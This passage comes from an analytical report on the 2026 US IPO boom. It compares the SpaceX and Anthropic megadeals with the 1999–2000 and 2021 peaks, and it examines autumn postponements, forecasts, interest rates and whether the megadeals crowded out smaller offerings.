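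Anthropic's funding needs are harder to judge from its losses. 凤凰网's *AI巨兽登场，要刷新全球IPO纪录* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's, gives its 2025 net loss as almost $42 billion, five times its 2024 loss, but also says it made an adjusted operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Net losses can include large accounting charges that use no cash, so they are a poor measure of how much a company has to raise. The $15 billion-a-year contract with SpaceX is a better guide, since a year of payments would alone take about a sixth of the $91.6 billion that Anthropic's own shares brought in.

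The contract also links the two largest IPOs. Anthropic raised money from investors and pays SpaceX for computing, while SpaceX raised money partly to build more data centers. Both offerings depended on the same demand for AI, so they are weaker evidence of a healthy market than two unrelated offerings of that size would be. The IPO total still does not count any money twice, because investors bought both sets of shares. The analyst Craig Moffett argued in October that SpaceX's spending needs customers outside the technology industry, according to EconoTimes. SpaceX did not disclose in its filing how much of its AI revenue came from such customers.

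Two bankers quoted in 杨's article linked the boom to AI's need for capital. Will Connolly of Goldman Sachs said that the need to raise equity for AI infrastructure had coincided with strong share prices and eager investors. Eddie Molloy of Morgan Stanley said that banks had waited years for a wave of IPOs from private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later, but that AI companies' need for capital had driven the wave instead and some deals unrelated to AI were still waiting. Both banks earned large fees from the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings, so the bankers' enthusiasm is unsurprising, but Molloy's remark is more convincing because it is less flattering to the market.

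Suppliers also sought capital. SB Energy, a developer of power plants and data centers backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, filed in September for an IPO that Renaissance expected to raise about $5 billion. It had only $213 million of revenue in 2025 but an order backlog of almost $500 billion. Nvidia and OpenAI were both customers and investors. Aggreko, which rents out generators, and Holtec Nuclear had also filed for IPOs.

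IPOs were only one source of this money. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leads AI's $235 billion dealmaking blitz*, put AI dealmaking in late October at $235 billion, which by coincidence matches Dealogic's later total for all of the year's IPOs.

### Stretching the label

Companies may be able to sell their shares at a higher price if they call themselves AI businesses, so they have a reason to stretch the term, which critics call AI washing. This would make the AI-linked portion of the IPO market look larger than it is, especially to anyone who relies on companies' own descriptions.

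Critics had some grounds for objecting to how SpaceX presented its AI business. The company reported a social network's advertising revenue under the heading "AI" and estimated its potential market in AI at $26.5 trillion, not far below the yearly output of the whole US economy. Its prospectus also contained the information readers needed to judge both, including the statement that nearly all of the segment's earlier revenue came from X.

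Investors had become more demanding by August. ION Analytics concluded that companies promoting their AI ambitions would have to support them with detailed evidence. Mike Bellin, who leads PwC's IPO practice, told ION that investors wanted prospectuses to disclose revenue growth, user growth and the number of customers spending above a set amount. Matthew Kennedy of Renaissance described a cycle in which enthusiasm for AI gives way to fears about losses and "circular spending", in which AI companies and their suppliers pay and invest in one another.

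The AI label was not always an advantage. In the first quarter, fear of disruption by AI had pushed down the value of software companies, and "AI-resistant" was the more attractive description. By September, Renaissance was presenting power equipment makers as part of the AI buildout. The electrical equipment business had changed little in those six months, but investors had a new reason to buy it. This is a good reason not to use the broad test alone, though the choice makes little difference to the 2026 totals, because companies that pass only the broad test account for about three percentage points of the money raised at either date.

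## Comparing 2026 with 2021, 1999–2000 and other peaks

US IPO proceeds vary far more from year to year than the economy does. According to Renaissance Capital, companies raised $78.2 billion in 2020 and $142.4 billion in 2021, but only $7.7 billion in 2022. The total recovered to $44.0 billion in 2025 and had reached at least $227.3 billion for 2026 by November.

That series starts in 2012, so it misses the dot-com peak. *Initial Public Offerings*, by the finance professor Jay Ritter (2026), gives annual totals back to 1960. Like Renaissance, Ritter leaves out SPACs, closed-end funds and over-allotment shares. He also leaves out ADRs, real estate investment trusts and any stock priced below $5, and most of his tables omit banks. Renaissance's total for 2014, for example, is $85.3 billion, while Ritter's is $42.2 billion. Alibaba's ADRs account for about half of the gap.

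Ritter would exclude SK Hynix because it sold ADRs and because it already traded in Seoul. Some databases record such a sale as an IPO when it comes with a new US listing, and Ritter has identified more than 110 of these cases to remove.

| Year | Renaissance's proceeds (number of IPOs) | Ritter's proceeds (number of IPOs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | – | $42.1 billion (677) |
| 1999 | – | $64.7 billion (476) |
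| 2000 | – | $64.8 billion (380) |
| 2001 | – | $35.3 billion (80) |
| 2014 | $85.3 billion (275) | $42.2 billion (206) |
| 2019 | $46.3 billion (163) | $39.3 billion (113) |
| 2020 | $78.2 billion (221) | $61.9 billion (165) |
| 2021 | $142.4 billion (397) | $119.4 billion (311) |
| 2022 | $7.7 billion (71) | $7.0 billion (38) |
| 2023 | $19.5 billion (109) | $11.9 billion (54) |
| 2024 | $29.6 billion (150) | $20.5 billion (72) |
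| 2025 | $44.0 billion (202) | $39.0 billion (90) |
| 2026, to November | At least $227.3 billion (over 121) | About $195 billion (estimate) |

The last figure is an estimate because Ritter's tables of proceeds end in 2025. His total was 84% of Renaissance's in 2021 and 89% in 2025. The estimate adds everything SpaceX and Anthropic raised to 86% of what other companies raised in 2026, which comes to about $109 billion by mid-July and $195 billion by November. Using 84% or 89% instead would change either figure by about $1 billion.

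### Adjusting for inflation

A dollar raised in 2021 was worth more than a dollar raised in 2026. Ritter also gives each year's proceeds in 2025 dollars, and his conversion implies that $1.00 in 2021 bought as much as about $1.215 in 2025. Assuming another 3% of inflation in 2026, Nasdaq's total for 2021 converts as follows:

- In 2025 dollars: $141 billion × 1.215 = $171 billion
- In 2026 dollars: $171 billion × 1.03 = $176 billion

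The $140 billion that Nasdaq reported in July was about a fifth below the 2021 total in real terms. This comparison assumes 3% inflation in 2026, which is a guess, but even with no inflation that year, the July total would have been $31 billion short.

Renaissance's 2021 total is $178 billion in 2026 dollars, so the $146 billion the firm had counted by September 8, 2026 was $32 billion short of an inflation-adjusted record. Anthropic's IPO then raised the 2026 total to 28% above the adjusted 2021 figure and 60% above the unadjusted one.

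In unadjusted dollars, 2026 broke the annual record in July if SK Hynix is counted and in November if it isn't. Adjusted for inflation, the record fell in November either way, because the total without SK Hynix, $200.8 billion, is still 13% above 2021's.

Inflation matters even more for the dot-com years, because prices have nearly doubled since then. Under Ritter's rules, companies raised $129 billion in 1999, $126 billion in 2000 and $149 billion in 2021, all in 2026 dollars. The estimated $109 billion raised by mid-July 2026 is below all three, although it covers little more than half a year. By November, the 2026 total was well above all three.

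Comparing single years understates the dot-com boom, which lasted two years and is still the largest by two-year total. In 2026 dollars, companies raised $255 billion in 1999 and 2000, about $235 billion in 2025 and 2026, and $228 billion in 2020 and 2021.

### Comparing the money with the stock market and the economy

A larger stock market can absorb larger offerings. US stocks were worth roughly $15 trillion in 1999 and 2000, $50 trillion in 2021 and $70 trillion in 2026. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, was $9.6 trillion in 1999, $10.3 trillion in 2000 and $23.7 trillion in 2021, and it is probably about $32 trillion in 2026. Dividing Ritter's proceeds by these figures gives the last two rows:

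| Measure, on Ritter's rules | 1999 | 2000 | 2021 | 2026, mid-July | 2026, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceeds | $64.7 billion | $64.8 billion | $119.4 billion | $109 billion | $195 billion |
| Proceeds in 2026 dollars | $129 billion | $126 billion | $149 billion | $109 billion | $195 billion |
| Share of stock market value | 0.43% | 0.43% | 0.24% | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| Share of GDP | 0.67% | 0.63% | 0.50% | 0.34% | 0.61% |

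In July 2026, the record for dollars raised still belonged to 2021, both before and after adjusting for inflation, and the dot-com years led on both ratios. Anthropic's offering then moved 2026 into first place on both dollar measures, but not on either ratio.

Rounding can't explain the gap between 2026 and 1999 in the market-value row. Relative to market value, the 2026 proceeds would match those of 1999 only if the US stock market were worth about $45 trillion, less than it was worth in 2021. The 2026 lead over 2021 is less certain, because it would disappear if the market were worth $82 trillion.

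Relative to GDP, 2026 comes much closer to 1999. About $20 billion more in proceeds would have made the two years equal. SK Hynix alone raised more than that by selling ADRs, which these totals exclude. But counting its ADRs would mean also counting those from 1999, when 26 foreign companies went public in the United States by selling ADRs.

To judge a boom, it is better to compare IPO proceeds with GDP than with total stock market value. High share prices raise both proceeds and market value, so dividing one by the other understates how unusual the year was.

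### What kind of companies went public

The peaks differ most in the number of companies that went public. Ritter counted 476 IPOs in 1999 and 311 in 2021. Renaissance, which uses looser rules for which IPOs to count, had counted only 121 for 2026 by November 10, according to Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market*. That was 36% fewer than a year earlier and put 2026 on pace for the lowest number since 2023. So although companies raised more money in 2026 than in any other year, it will probably end with fewer IPOs than 2024, when they raised only $29.6 billion.

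| | 1999 | 2000 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age of the company | 5 years | 6 years | 11 years | 12 years |
| Median proceeds, in 2025 dollars | $119 million | $147 million | $243 million | $246 million |
| Companies with losses | 76% | 81% | 75% | 53% |
| Technology companies, share of IPOs | 78% | 69% | 39% | 34% |
| Technology companies, share of proceeds | 52% | 66% | 50% | 56% |

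All these figures are Ritter's or are calculated from his. His 2025 median of $246 million is about sixteen times Renaissance's $15 million because he excludes the many tiny companies with very low-priced shares. Among operating companies of reasonable size, the typical IPO was as large in 2025 as in 2021.

No comparable median deal size exists yet for 2026. In the first quarter, 22 of the 34 IPOs raised at least $100 million, according to Renaissance Capital's *1Q 2026 US IPO Market Review* (2026), so the median was at least that much. S&P Global counted six IPOs above $2 billion in the first half, the same number as in the first half of 2021. But 2021 also had many offerings between $500 million and $1 billion. Mondaq's *2026 IPO Report* counts 45 that year, compared with 13 in 2025.

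The largest companies that went public in 2026 were bigger than any in earlier peaks. The 311 companies that Ritter counts for 2021 had a combined value of $1.2 trillion at their first closing prices, or about $1.5 trillion in 2026 dollars. SpaceX alone was worth about $2.1 trillion at its first close, and Anthropic was worth almost $1.8 trillion.

SpaceX and Anthropic together added $3.9 trillion of newly listed stock, about 5.5% of the value of the US market. The new companies of 1999 added 4.3% and those of 2021 added 2.4%. 2026 is ahead of the dot-com years by this measure, but not by the ratios based on proceeds, because SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares worth only 4% of their first-day value. In 1999, 2000 and 2021, the figure for new companies was about 10%. Much of the remaining stock can reach the market when the lock-ups end, so 2026 will affect the supply of shares well beyond the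 year.

**Age.** SpaceX was 24 years old, twice the median for 2025 IPOs. Anthropic, founded in 2021 according to Xinhua, was five, the same as the median for 1999. But it had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, whereas the median technology company that went public in 1999 had sales of $12 million in the year before its IPO. Age is a poor guide to how developed a company is when private investors can give a young company tens of billions of dollars.

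**Profits.** In the 1980s, 19% of companies going public were losing money. In each of the three earlier peak years, at least three-quarters were. The 2026 share is unknown, but SpaceX and Anthropic both reported losses, so loss-making companies raised at least 69% of the year's money by Renaissance's count.

Technology companies made up 78% of IPOs in 1999 but raised only 52% of the money, because most of them were small and some old businesses also went public, including United Parcel Service, which raised about $5.5 billion that November. In 2026, by contrast, a handful of AI-linked companies raised more than four-fifths of the money, while most of the companies that went public were in other industries.

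Health care companies accounted for 144 of the 397 IPOs that Renaissance Capital counted in 2021, more than technology's 124. Health care was also prominent in October 2026, when seven of the nine IPOs were in biopharma. The industrial sector raised only $10.9 billion in 2021, but by Renaissance's September tally, 2026 was its best year in more than a decade, even without SpaceX. Much of that came from companies that supply power equipment.

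### What drove each peak

In 1999 and 2000, the internet was new to most businesses, and investors expected the first companies in each market to dominate it. Companies therefore raced to raise money before they had profits or, in many cases, much revenue. Venture capital funds, which invest in young private companies, had backed 61% of the companies that went public in those two years, up from 35% between 1990 and 1998.

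The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main interest rate from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, so cheap borrowing does not explain the 1999–2000 IPO boom. Investors who expected a company's sales to double every year had little reason to care about a rise of one or two percentage points.

**2021.** Interest rates mattered much more in 2021. The Federal Reserve had cut its rate to nearly zero in March 2020 and kept it there for two years. Low rates make profits far in the future worth more today. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $91 at an interest rate of 1%, but only $61 at 5%. Companies with no profits yet gain the most, and the IPOs of 2021 included many of them. Ritter counts 89 life science companies, of which 55 had no sales.

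Small investors added to the demand. Many had saved money during the pandemic and opened accounts with commission-free brokers. The boom also included SPACs, which raised even more than ordinary IPOs.

Private investors also took advantage of the 2021 boom to list their companies. Venture-backed companies raised $74.7 billion that year, and private equity-backed companies raised $50.4 billion. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised rates quickly, and IPO proceeds fell by 95%. The war in Ukraine and a sharp fall in share prices came in the same year, so the whole drop can't be attributed to interest rates. But it is still good evidence that the 2021 boom depended on low rates.

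**2026.** AI companies needed more money for chips and data centers than they could easily borrow, and some had become enormous before they listed. Renaissance credits AI spending first, followed by good returns on recent IPOs and a growing backlog of companies ready to list. The backlog had built up over four slow years. In 2025, only nine venture-backed technology companies went public, compared with a ten-year average of 20.

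Companies staying private for longer is only part of the explanation, since Anthropic listed five years after its founding. Private investors had funded both Anthropic and SpaceX until they were among the most valuable companies in the world. When companies that large go public, a boom can produce record proceeds from very few IPOs.

Conditions were not especially good for most companies. Renaissance Capital blamed the weak first quarter on falling technology stocks, new tariffs, trouble in private lending and war in the Middle East. According to its *July IPO Market Update* (2026), worries about AI spending and the Iran war held back offerings in July. Interest rates were rising by autumn, when several companies postponed their IPOs.

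Rising rates therefore make 2026 more like 1999 than 2021. They also help explain why so few companies went public. A maker of consumer devices can wait a year for a better share price, but an AI developer that falls behind on computing may lose customers to a rival. The companies that went ahead in a poor market were disproportionately those with the largest and most urgent need for cash.

### Whether a record signals a market top

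Some investors read a record IPO year as a warning that share prices are about to fall. They reason that owners know their companies better than outsiders do and choose to sell when the price is high. New shares also compete with existing ones for investors' money. A strategist quoted in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) said that Anthropic's record offering had come late in the AI boom.

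Stock prices and the number of IPOs both fell after the two most recent peaks before 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite peaked in March 2000 and had lost 78% by October 2002. Ritter's count of IPOs fell from 380 in 2000 to 80 in 2001, and proceeds kept falling until 2003. The count fell again from 311 in 2021 to 38 in 2022, when the S&P 500 lost 18%.

The S&P 500 did not regain its 2000 high until 2007. It recovered much faster after falling in 2022, and an investor who bought at the end of 2021 was up about 50% by mid-December 2025, based on the yearly returns that Renaissance lists. Someone who sold because of the 2021 record and never bought back in avoided the 2022 loss but missed three years of gains.

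Two peaks are also a selective sample. Proceeds have set a new annual record twelve times in Ritter's series, not counting 1960, its first year, or 2026. If records signal market tops, share prices should usually have fallen afterwards:

| Record year | S&P 500 in the next year, with dividends |
|---|---|
| 1961 | −9% |
| 1969 | +4% |
| 1972 | −15% |
| 1983 | +6% |
| 1986 | +5% |
| 1991 | +8% |
| 1992 | +10% |
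| 1993 | +1% |
| 1996 | +33% |
| 1999 | −9% |
| 2000 | −12% |
| 2021 | −18% |

The index fell after five of the twelve records and rose after seven. From 1961 to 2025 it fell in 14 of 65 years (22%), so declines were about twice as common after a record as in general. This suggests a link, but the evidence is weak, because five or more declines in twelve would occur about one time in ten even if records had nothing to do with later returns. The records of 1999 and 2000 also belong to the same boom, so the table contains fewer than twelve independent cases.

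An investor who took the 1996 record as a sign of a market peak and sold at the end of that year would have missed the S&P 500 more than doubling by March 2000. Even at its low in October 2002, after the crash, the index was slightly above its level at the end of 1996.

Academic research gives the argument some support, but mostly with broader measures than IPO proceeds. In *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000), Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler measured stock as a share of all the stock and debt that companies issued. From 1928 to 1997, US market returns tended to be low after that share was high. One interpretation is that companies sell stock when it is overpriced.

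Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, in *Rational IPO Waves* (2005), explain a similar pattern without assuming mispricing. If investors become willing to accept lower returns, share prices rise and more companies choose to go public. Later returns are lower because investors have paid more for the same profits. On this view, modest returns should follow an IPO wave, but there is no particular reason to expect a crash.

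Third, the pattern may be partly an illusion of hindsight. Alexander Butler, Gustavo Grullon and James Weston made this case against Baker and Wurgler's result in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?* (2005). If companies issue more stock as prices rise and stop when prices fall, then looking back, issuance will always appear to peak just before a decline, even though nobody could have predicted it. A few large crashes are enough to produce the effect. This is a serious problem for anyone using IPO records as a signal, because an investor can't know during a boom whether this year's record will be the last.

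Total issuance was also less extreme in 2026 than IPO proceeds alone suggest. Companies raised $307.7 billion from IPOs, follow-on offerings and convertible securities in the first half, according to S&P Global. They raised $376.1 billion in the first half of 2021, before adjusting for inflation. The first-half figures exclude Anthropic's later offering, but they also exclude much of the money raised in 2021.

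At their offer prices, SpaceX was valued at about 95 times its 2025 revenue and Anthropic at about 45 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The median technology IPO was priced at 27 times the previous year's sales in 1999, 32 times in 2000 and 15 times in 2021. Anthropic's revenue was growing far faster than that of most companies in those years, which justifies some of the difference, but the valuations still leave little room for results below investors' expectations.

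The pricing of ordinary IPOs was much calmer. In 1999, 48% of companies sold their shares above the price range they first announced, compared with 26% in 2021. In the first half of 2026, only 10 of 74 companies (14%) did, and another 10 priced below their range, so investors seem to have been selective about new stocks. The owners of the largest companies weren't rushing to cash out through the offerings either, since nearly all the shares SpaceX and Anthropic sold were new.

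Technology stocks began to fall before Anthropic listed, so its IPO did not start the decline. On December 4, about two weeks after the listing, US stocks lost roughly $1 trillion in value following a report about OpenAI's revenue (Faridi, 2026, *US Stocks Lose Nearly $1 Trillion As Nvidia, AMD And Broadcom Plunge*). Most S&P 500 stocks rose that day, and the losses were concentrated in chip and technology companies. The gains elsewhere are only mildly reassuring, because many stocks outside technology also held up well for months after the Nasdaq Composite peaked in March 2000.

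## Checking whether the market was open to other companies

In the third quarter of 2026, 26 operating companies went public in the United States and raised $34 billion, according to Nasdaq economists' figures in EconoTimes' *Nasdaq IPOs Fall to 46 as Issuers Reconsider Listing Timing* (2026). SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion of that. The other 25 companies raised $7.5 billion, just over a quarter of the $27 billion that 41 companies other than SpaceX had raised in the second quarter. Going public became harder for ordinary companies while the annual total was reaching its record.

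### Signs other than proceeds

Five other signs help show whether a company without a famous name can go public on reasonable terms, though each can mislead if used alone.

| Sign | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operating-company IPOs | How many businesses completed an offering | Many tiny offerings can inflate it |
| Range of industries | Whether investors want more than one kind of company | A single month often has too few IPOs to judge |
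| Price compared with the filed range | Whether investors paid what the banks expected | It leaves out companies that gave up |
| Postponed and withdrawn offerings | Which companies gave up, at least for now | Some companies give up without announcing it |
| New filings | How many companies want to go public | Many filers never complete an IPO |

Comparing IPO prices with their announced ranges is least reliable in a bad market, because companies that postpone are left out. If five companies could sell shares only below their ranges, and two accepted the lower price while three postponed, the statistics would include only the two. In the first half of 2026, as many companies priced above their range as below it, but that count covers only completed offerings.

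Lists of postponed offerings are incomplete because companies can submit a draft registration statement to the SEC confidentially, and may never have to tell the public if they change their minds at this stage. The data center operator Switch submitted its draft confidentially, as Wang (2026) reported in *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*.

A company that postpones its IPO can leave its registration statement on file and update it later, while one that withdraws the statement has to file a new one to go public.

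### July to September

Without SK Hynix, July was weaker than a year earlier. S&P Global counted seven IPOs that raised $3.0 billion, compared with eight that raised $4.0 billion in July 2025. No other operating company went public in the week of SK Hynix's offering, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* (2026). But that week followed the July 4 holiday, so the lack of other IPOs is only weak evidence that SK Hynix kept them away.

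The seven companies at least came from a range of industries. Health care had the most IPOs, with only two, and the other five companies included a sandwich chain, a data center operator and a nuclear company.

Ten companies raised $1.8 billion in August, slightly more than the ten-year average of $1.7 billion for the month, according to Renaissance figures in the blog post *ipo window liquidity and the fall test*. Six of them raised at least $100 million.

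Bankers and advisers expected a busy September in 2026. Will Braeutigam, who leads IPO work at the accounting firm Deloitte, told ION Analytics that the two weeks after Labor Day in 2025 had been the busiest such stretch in a decade, apart from 2021. But only about a dozen companies went public in September 2026.

| Period in 2026 | IPOs, without the megadeals | Money raised, without the megadeals |
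|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 34 | $9.9 billion |
| Second quarter | 47 | $29.8 billion |
| July | 7 | $2.8 billion |
| August | 10 | $1.8 billion |
| September | About 12 | About $3 billion |
| October | 9 | Not available |

Most of these figures come from Renaissance. The September count is the 121 IPOs Renaissance had counted by November 10 minus those in the other months, and the September proceeds are Nasdaq's quarterly total minus July and August. Both September figures are approximate, but the third quarter was clearly weak. Excluding SK Hynix, about 29 companies raised $7.5 billion, less than half the number of companies and about half the money in the third quarter of 2025.

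The decline was steeper on Nasdaq, where 15 operating companies went public, down from 46 a year earlier. SPAC IPOs rose from 30 to 31. Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, described the conditions as a "modest softening", which seems too mild for a two-thirds fall in operating-company IPOs. But tiny offerings had inflated the 2025 figure, so the fall overstates how much harder it had become for a reasonably sized business to list.

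### New filings held up better than IPOs

Companies still wanted to go public. Renaissance Capital counted 171 initial filings in the first eight months of 2026, almost as many as the 176 in the same period of 2025. But the number of completed IPOs was down 36% by November 10. The shortfall therefore came mainly from companies that had filed but had not completed an offering by then.

Filings slowed from 29 in May to 16 in August. Of the 92 companies with new or recently updated filings on September 8, only 24 wanted to raise $50 million or more. A long list of filers can therefore contain few offerings large enough for a large fund to consider.

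The number of companies in the IPO backlog is a better guide than the dollar amount they seek to raise. At the end of July, S&P Global counted 75 companies seeking a total of $3.2 billion, with the largest offering at $300 million. But Holtec Nuclear had filed on July 10 for an IPO that Renaissance expected to raise $2 billion. S&P probably uses the amounts stated in the filings, and a company's first filing often gives only a placeholder.

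### Who postponed

Most of the best-known companies that gave up on their IPOs in the autumn did so around the end of September. The table also includes two much smaller companies that ran into trouble in October.

| Company | Business | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Holtec Nuclear | Nuclear equipment | Withdrew its registration on September 25 |
| Oura | Smart rings | Announced a postponement on September 29 |
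| SB Energy | Power plants and data centers | Postponed an IPO expected to raise $5 billion |
| Nscale | AI computing | Postponed until later in the year |
| Switch | Data centers | Postponed until later in the year |
| EG Group | Fuel stations and shops | Postponed |
| Bamboo Insurance | Insurance | Postponed |
| Kepuni Holdings | Manufacturing in China | Withdrew a $15 million IPO in October |
| Gravitics | Space systems | Cut the size of its offering by 60% in October |

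The entries for EG Group and Bamboo come from a *Financial Times* report summarized in Ecorazzi's *Wall Street’s IPO Market Loses Momentum as Investors Become More Selective* (2026). A delay may have causes other than weak demand. Nscale also had to answer comments from SEC staff, according to one of Wang's sources.

Oura is the most informative case because it stopped its offering hours before it was due to set a price, when its banks already knew what investors would pay. The company blamed uncertainty in the IPO market and said that investor demand remained strong. But a person familiar with the offering told Wang that few long-only funds had taken part. Companies want these funds as stable owners because they buy shares to hold and don't bet on falling prices. Both accounts could be true if hedge funds placed most of the orders, but a company in Oura's position has a strong incentive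 to describe demand as strong.

Finance professor Jay Ritter said in *Is Anthropic the IPO market's last hope for 2026?* (Chittum, 2026) that some companies had pulled their IPOs because they would not accept a lower valuation. "It's a question of price," he said. On this view, the market was open, but at prices many owners disliked.

Tarn Meters, the invented company, shows why owners might refuse to sell at a lower price. Tarn needs $120 million for its factory and can raise it by selling 8 million new shares at $15. If investors will pay only $11, it has to sell 10.9 million. The buyers of the new shares would then own 21% of the company instead of 17%, leaving the existing owners a smaller share of any future profit. If the factory can wait a year, postponing may be the better choice.

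### October to early December

October's IPOs came from a much narrower range of industries than July's. Seven of the nine companies were in biopharma, and all three companies planning IPOs in the second week of November were in health care, as Institutional Investor reported.

Biotech companies can often list when others can't because specialist funds follow the sector closely and frequently invest before the IPO. At least five hedge funds held shares in Lycia Therapeutics before it went public in October, and three of them each owned between 9% and 11% of the company. These investors judge a drug developer mostly on its science and trial results, which have little to do with spending on data centers, but a ring maker or an insurer can't count on them to buy its shares.

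Even some health care companies needed outside support or reduced their offerings. Windward Bio, a Swiss developer of antibodies, planned to raise up to about $185 million in November, and the drug company Sanofi agreed to invest another $50 million privately. vVardis, which makes a treatment for early tooth decay, reduced its offering before listing on the NYSE, according to The CODEW's *IPO Watch* (2026).

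Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, at a price above its range. Judged by price alone, November would look like an excellent month to go public.

By early December there was still little sign of a wider recovery. Kristen Grippi of the investment bank Evercore said that cloud companies that had put off their IPOs had not abandoned them, but might raise money in other ways in the coming quarters if stocks stayed volatile. Grippi also expected health care and industrial companies to draw more attention in 2027. CFi.CN's *散户力量推动IPO市场 工业AI链成2026主线* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reported these remarks on December 3.

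### What Nasdaq's IPO Pulse predicted

The IPO Pulse is a leading index. It combines measures that tend to change before IPO activity does, such as share valuations, market volatility and interest rates. A company needs months to prepare an IPO, so favorable conditions in spring may lead to more listings in autumn. The index can't show whether a particular company will list.

Its record in 2026 was mixed. Nasdaq's *Drivers of IPOs Supportive to Start 2026* described conditions at the start of the year as favorable. The first quarter was weak, partly because of a war that no financial index could have predicted, but the second quarter was strong.

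In July the economists forecast an upswing into late 2026, but the number of IPOs fell from 48 in the second quarter to about 30 in the third, by Renaissance's count, and October had only nine. The money raised rose again in November, but only because Anthropic listed, and the index is meant to detect a broad upswing rather than one company's decision to list.

The index's September reading was the lowest in six months. Nasdaq's economists discussed it on October 8, after Oura and Holtec had given up on their IPOs, so it was of little use as a warning. They noted that earlier downturns in the index had been more severe and still expected IPO activity to remain solid into early 2027. Their optimism calls for some caution because Nasdaq has a commercial interest in listings, though an index based on published market data is harder to skew than a chief executive's opinion.

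### Other forecasts and the outcome

Goldman Sachs forecast that US IPOs would raise $160 billion in 2026. In September, Renaissance Capital predicted 200 IPOs and $275 billion for the year, including 40 to 70 more "sizable" offerings by the end of December.

| Forecast | Predicted IPOs | Outcome | Predicted money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq's economists, July | An upswing into late 2026 | A fall | No figure | – |
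| Goldman Sachs | – | – | $160 billion | At least $227.3 billion |
| Renaissance, September | 200 | 121 by November 10 | $275 billion | At least $227.3 billion |

By November, the market had reached at least 83% of the proceeds Renaissance predicted but only about 60% of the IPOs. To reach 200 IPOs, another 79 companies would have to go public in the last seven weeks of the year. At October's pace, 2026 would end with about 135.

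Goldman's $160 billion forecast was too low by at least $67 billion, but that error also depends on one company, Anthropic. Without it, the total would have been at least $146 billion, and the forecast would have looked good. Renaissance had warned that its own forecast depended on the timing of a few very large IPOs, possibly including OpenAI's. When one offering can raise more than $80 billion, a forecast of annual proceeds is largely a guess about which giant companies will list before December 31. The number of IPOs is a fairer test of whether forecasters understood the market.

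By that test, the advisers who spoke to ION Analytics in August were also too optimistic. Mike Bellin of PwC said that the fourth quarter looked set to be very active and that some companies planning to list in 2027 were asking whether they could do it in 2026. Ilir Mujalovic of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb was more careful, calling the market "generally open, but not for all industries". That was accurate in August, but by October the market was less open than he had described.

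### Interest rates, AI and the election

The Federal Reserve raised its target range for interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point on September 16, to between 3.75% and 4%. Holtec withdrew its IPO nine days later, and Oura postponed its own within two weeks. The rise itself was small. If the rate used to value a company goes from 4% to 4.25%, a profit expected in ten years loses only about 2% of its value today. Companies had trouble because investors had also become worried about long-term borrowing costs. Bellin told ION that many companies preparing to list had more debt than the market might accept, and higher rates make that debt more expensive to refinance.

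But interest rates can't explain which companies postponed their IPOs. Biopharma companies kept going public while businesses with large revenues postponed, even though higher rates should have hurt drug developers most, because they wait longer for profits than most companies. The IPO market was also weak in July, two months before the rate increase.

Doubts about AI spending explain the pattern better. Four of the seven larger companies in the table of postponements supply power, equipment or computing for the AI buildout. In *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*, Goswami (2026) observed in September that investments directly in AI were holding up, while smaller deals further down the chain had become fragile. That difference also fits Anthropic's success in November.

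The two explanations overlap because companies that build data centers borrow heavily. Wang linked rising rates to a sell-off in the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. After the sell-off, a similar company that wanted to list had to accept a lower valuation and pay more for its debt.

Doubts about AI do not directly explain why Oura, EG Group and Bamboo stopped their IPOs, but they may have made investors more nervous in general. ION reported that worries about AI had already contributed to weak debuts in July by the sandwich chain Jersey Mike's and the clothing company Reformation, although investors also thought the companies' valuations were high. EconoTimes reported that Matt Kennedy of Renaissance did not expect a major rebound in IPOs by the end of the year unless enthusiasm for AI stocks returned.

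The midterm elections on November 3 probably shifted some IPO dates but had little other effect. Companies often avoid pricing an IPO just before an election because a surprising result can move the market, so the midterms were a plausible reason to avoid late October. But if the election had been the main obstacle, other companies should have returned soon afterwards. Only three planned to price their shares the following week, all in health care.

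### Whether megadeals crowded out other IPOs

*Bank-of-America-Chef* (Dobler, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, said Anthropic's IPO was pushing some smaller offerings into 2027. This is the most direct evidence of crowding out. Moynihan is in a good position to know, because a large bank sees its clients' plans before the public does. But he also said that the deals remained viable, according to EconoTimes, so by this account Anthropic delayed these IPOs but did not stop them.

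Two people told Wang in October that companies were reluctant to compete with Anthropic for institutional investors' attention and capital. At the start of September, CFi.CN's *Anthropic巨额IPO阴影笼罩 其他公司上市窗口被压缩* (2026) had already reported that companies were worried about competing with it for long-term investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bankers said smaller companies outside popular themes such as AI infrastructure and defense were struggling to get noticed.

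A large IPO can leave investors with less money and less time for other companies. Anthropic's IPO raised only about 0.13% of the value of the US stock market, so it could not have used up investors' money in general. But it raised more than twice as much as all US IPOs in 2025 combined, and the funds that regularly buy new shares have limited cash. Their managers also have limited time. A fund manager who spends a week studying Anthropic may skip meetings with five smaller companies, even if the fund could afford shares in all of them.

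CFi.CN also reported that 14 larger companies had hurried to list in the month before SpaceX's IPO and that their shares had since fallen by an average of 9.5%. Their rush to list suggests that they feared competing with SpaceX. The losses are weaker evidence, because the July fall in technology stocks could have caused them. A better test would compare the 14 with similar companies that listed at another time.

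Academic research supports a limited form of crowding out. Matías Braun and Borja Larrain, in *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (2009), found that in emerging markets an IPO lowers the prices of stocks that tend to move with the new one, compared with other stocks. The effect was stronger for large IPOs. It was also stronger in markets with fewer links to foreign investors, so it should be weaker in the United States. The study measured the prices of stocks already trading, which is only indirect evidence about whether other companies can list.

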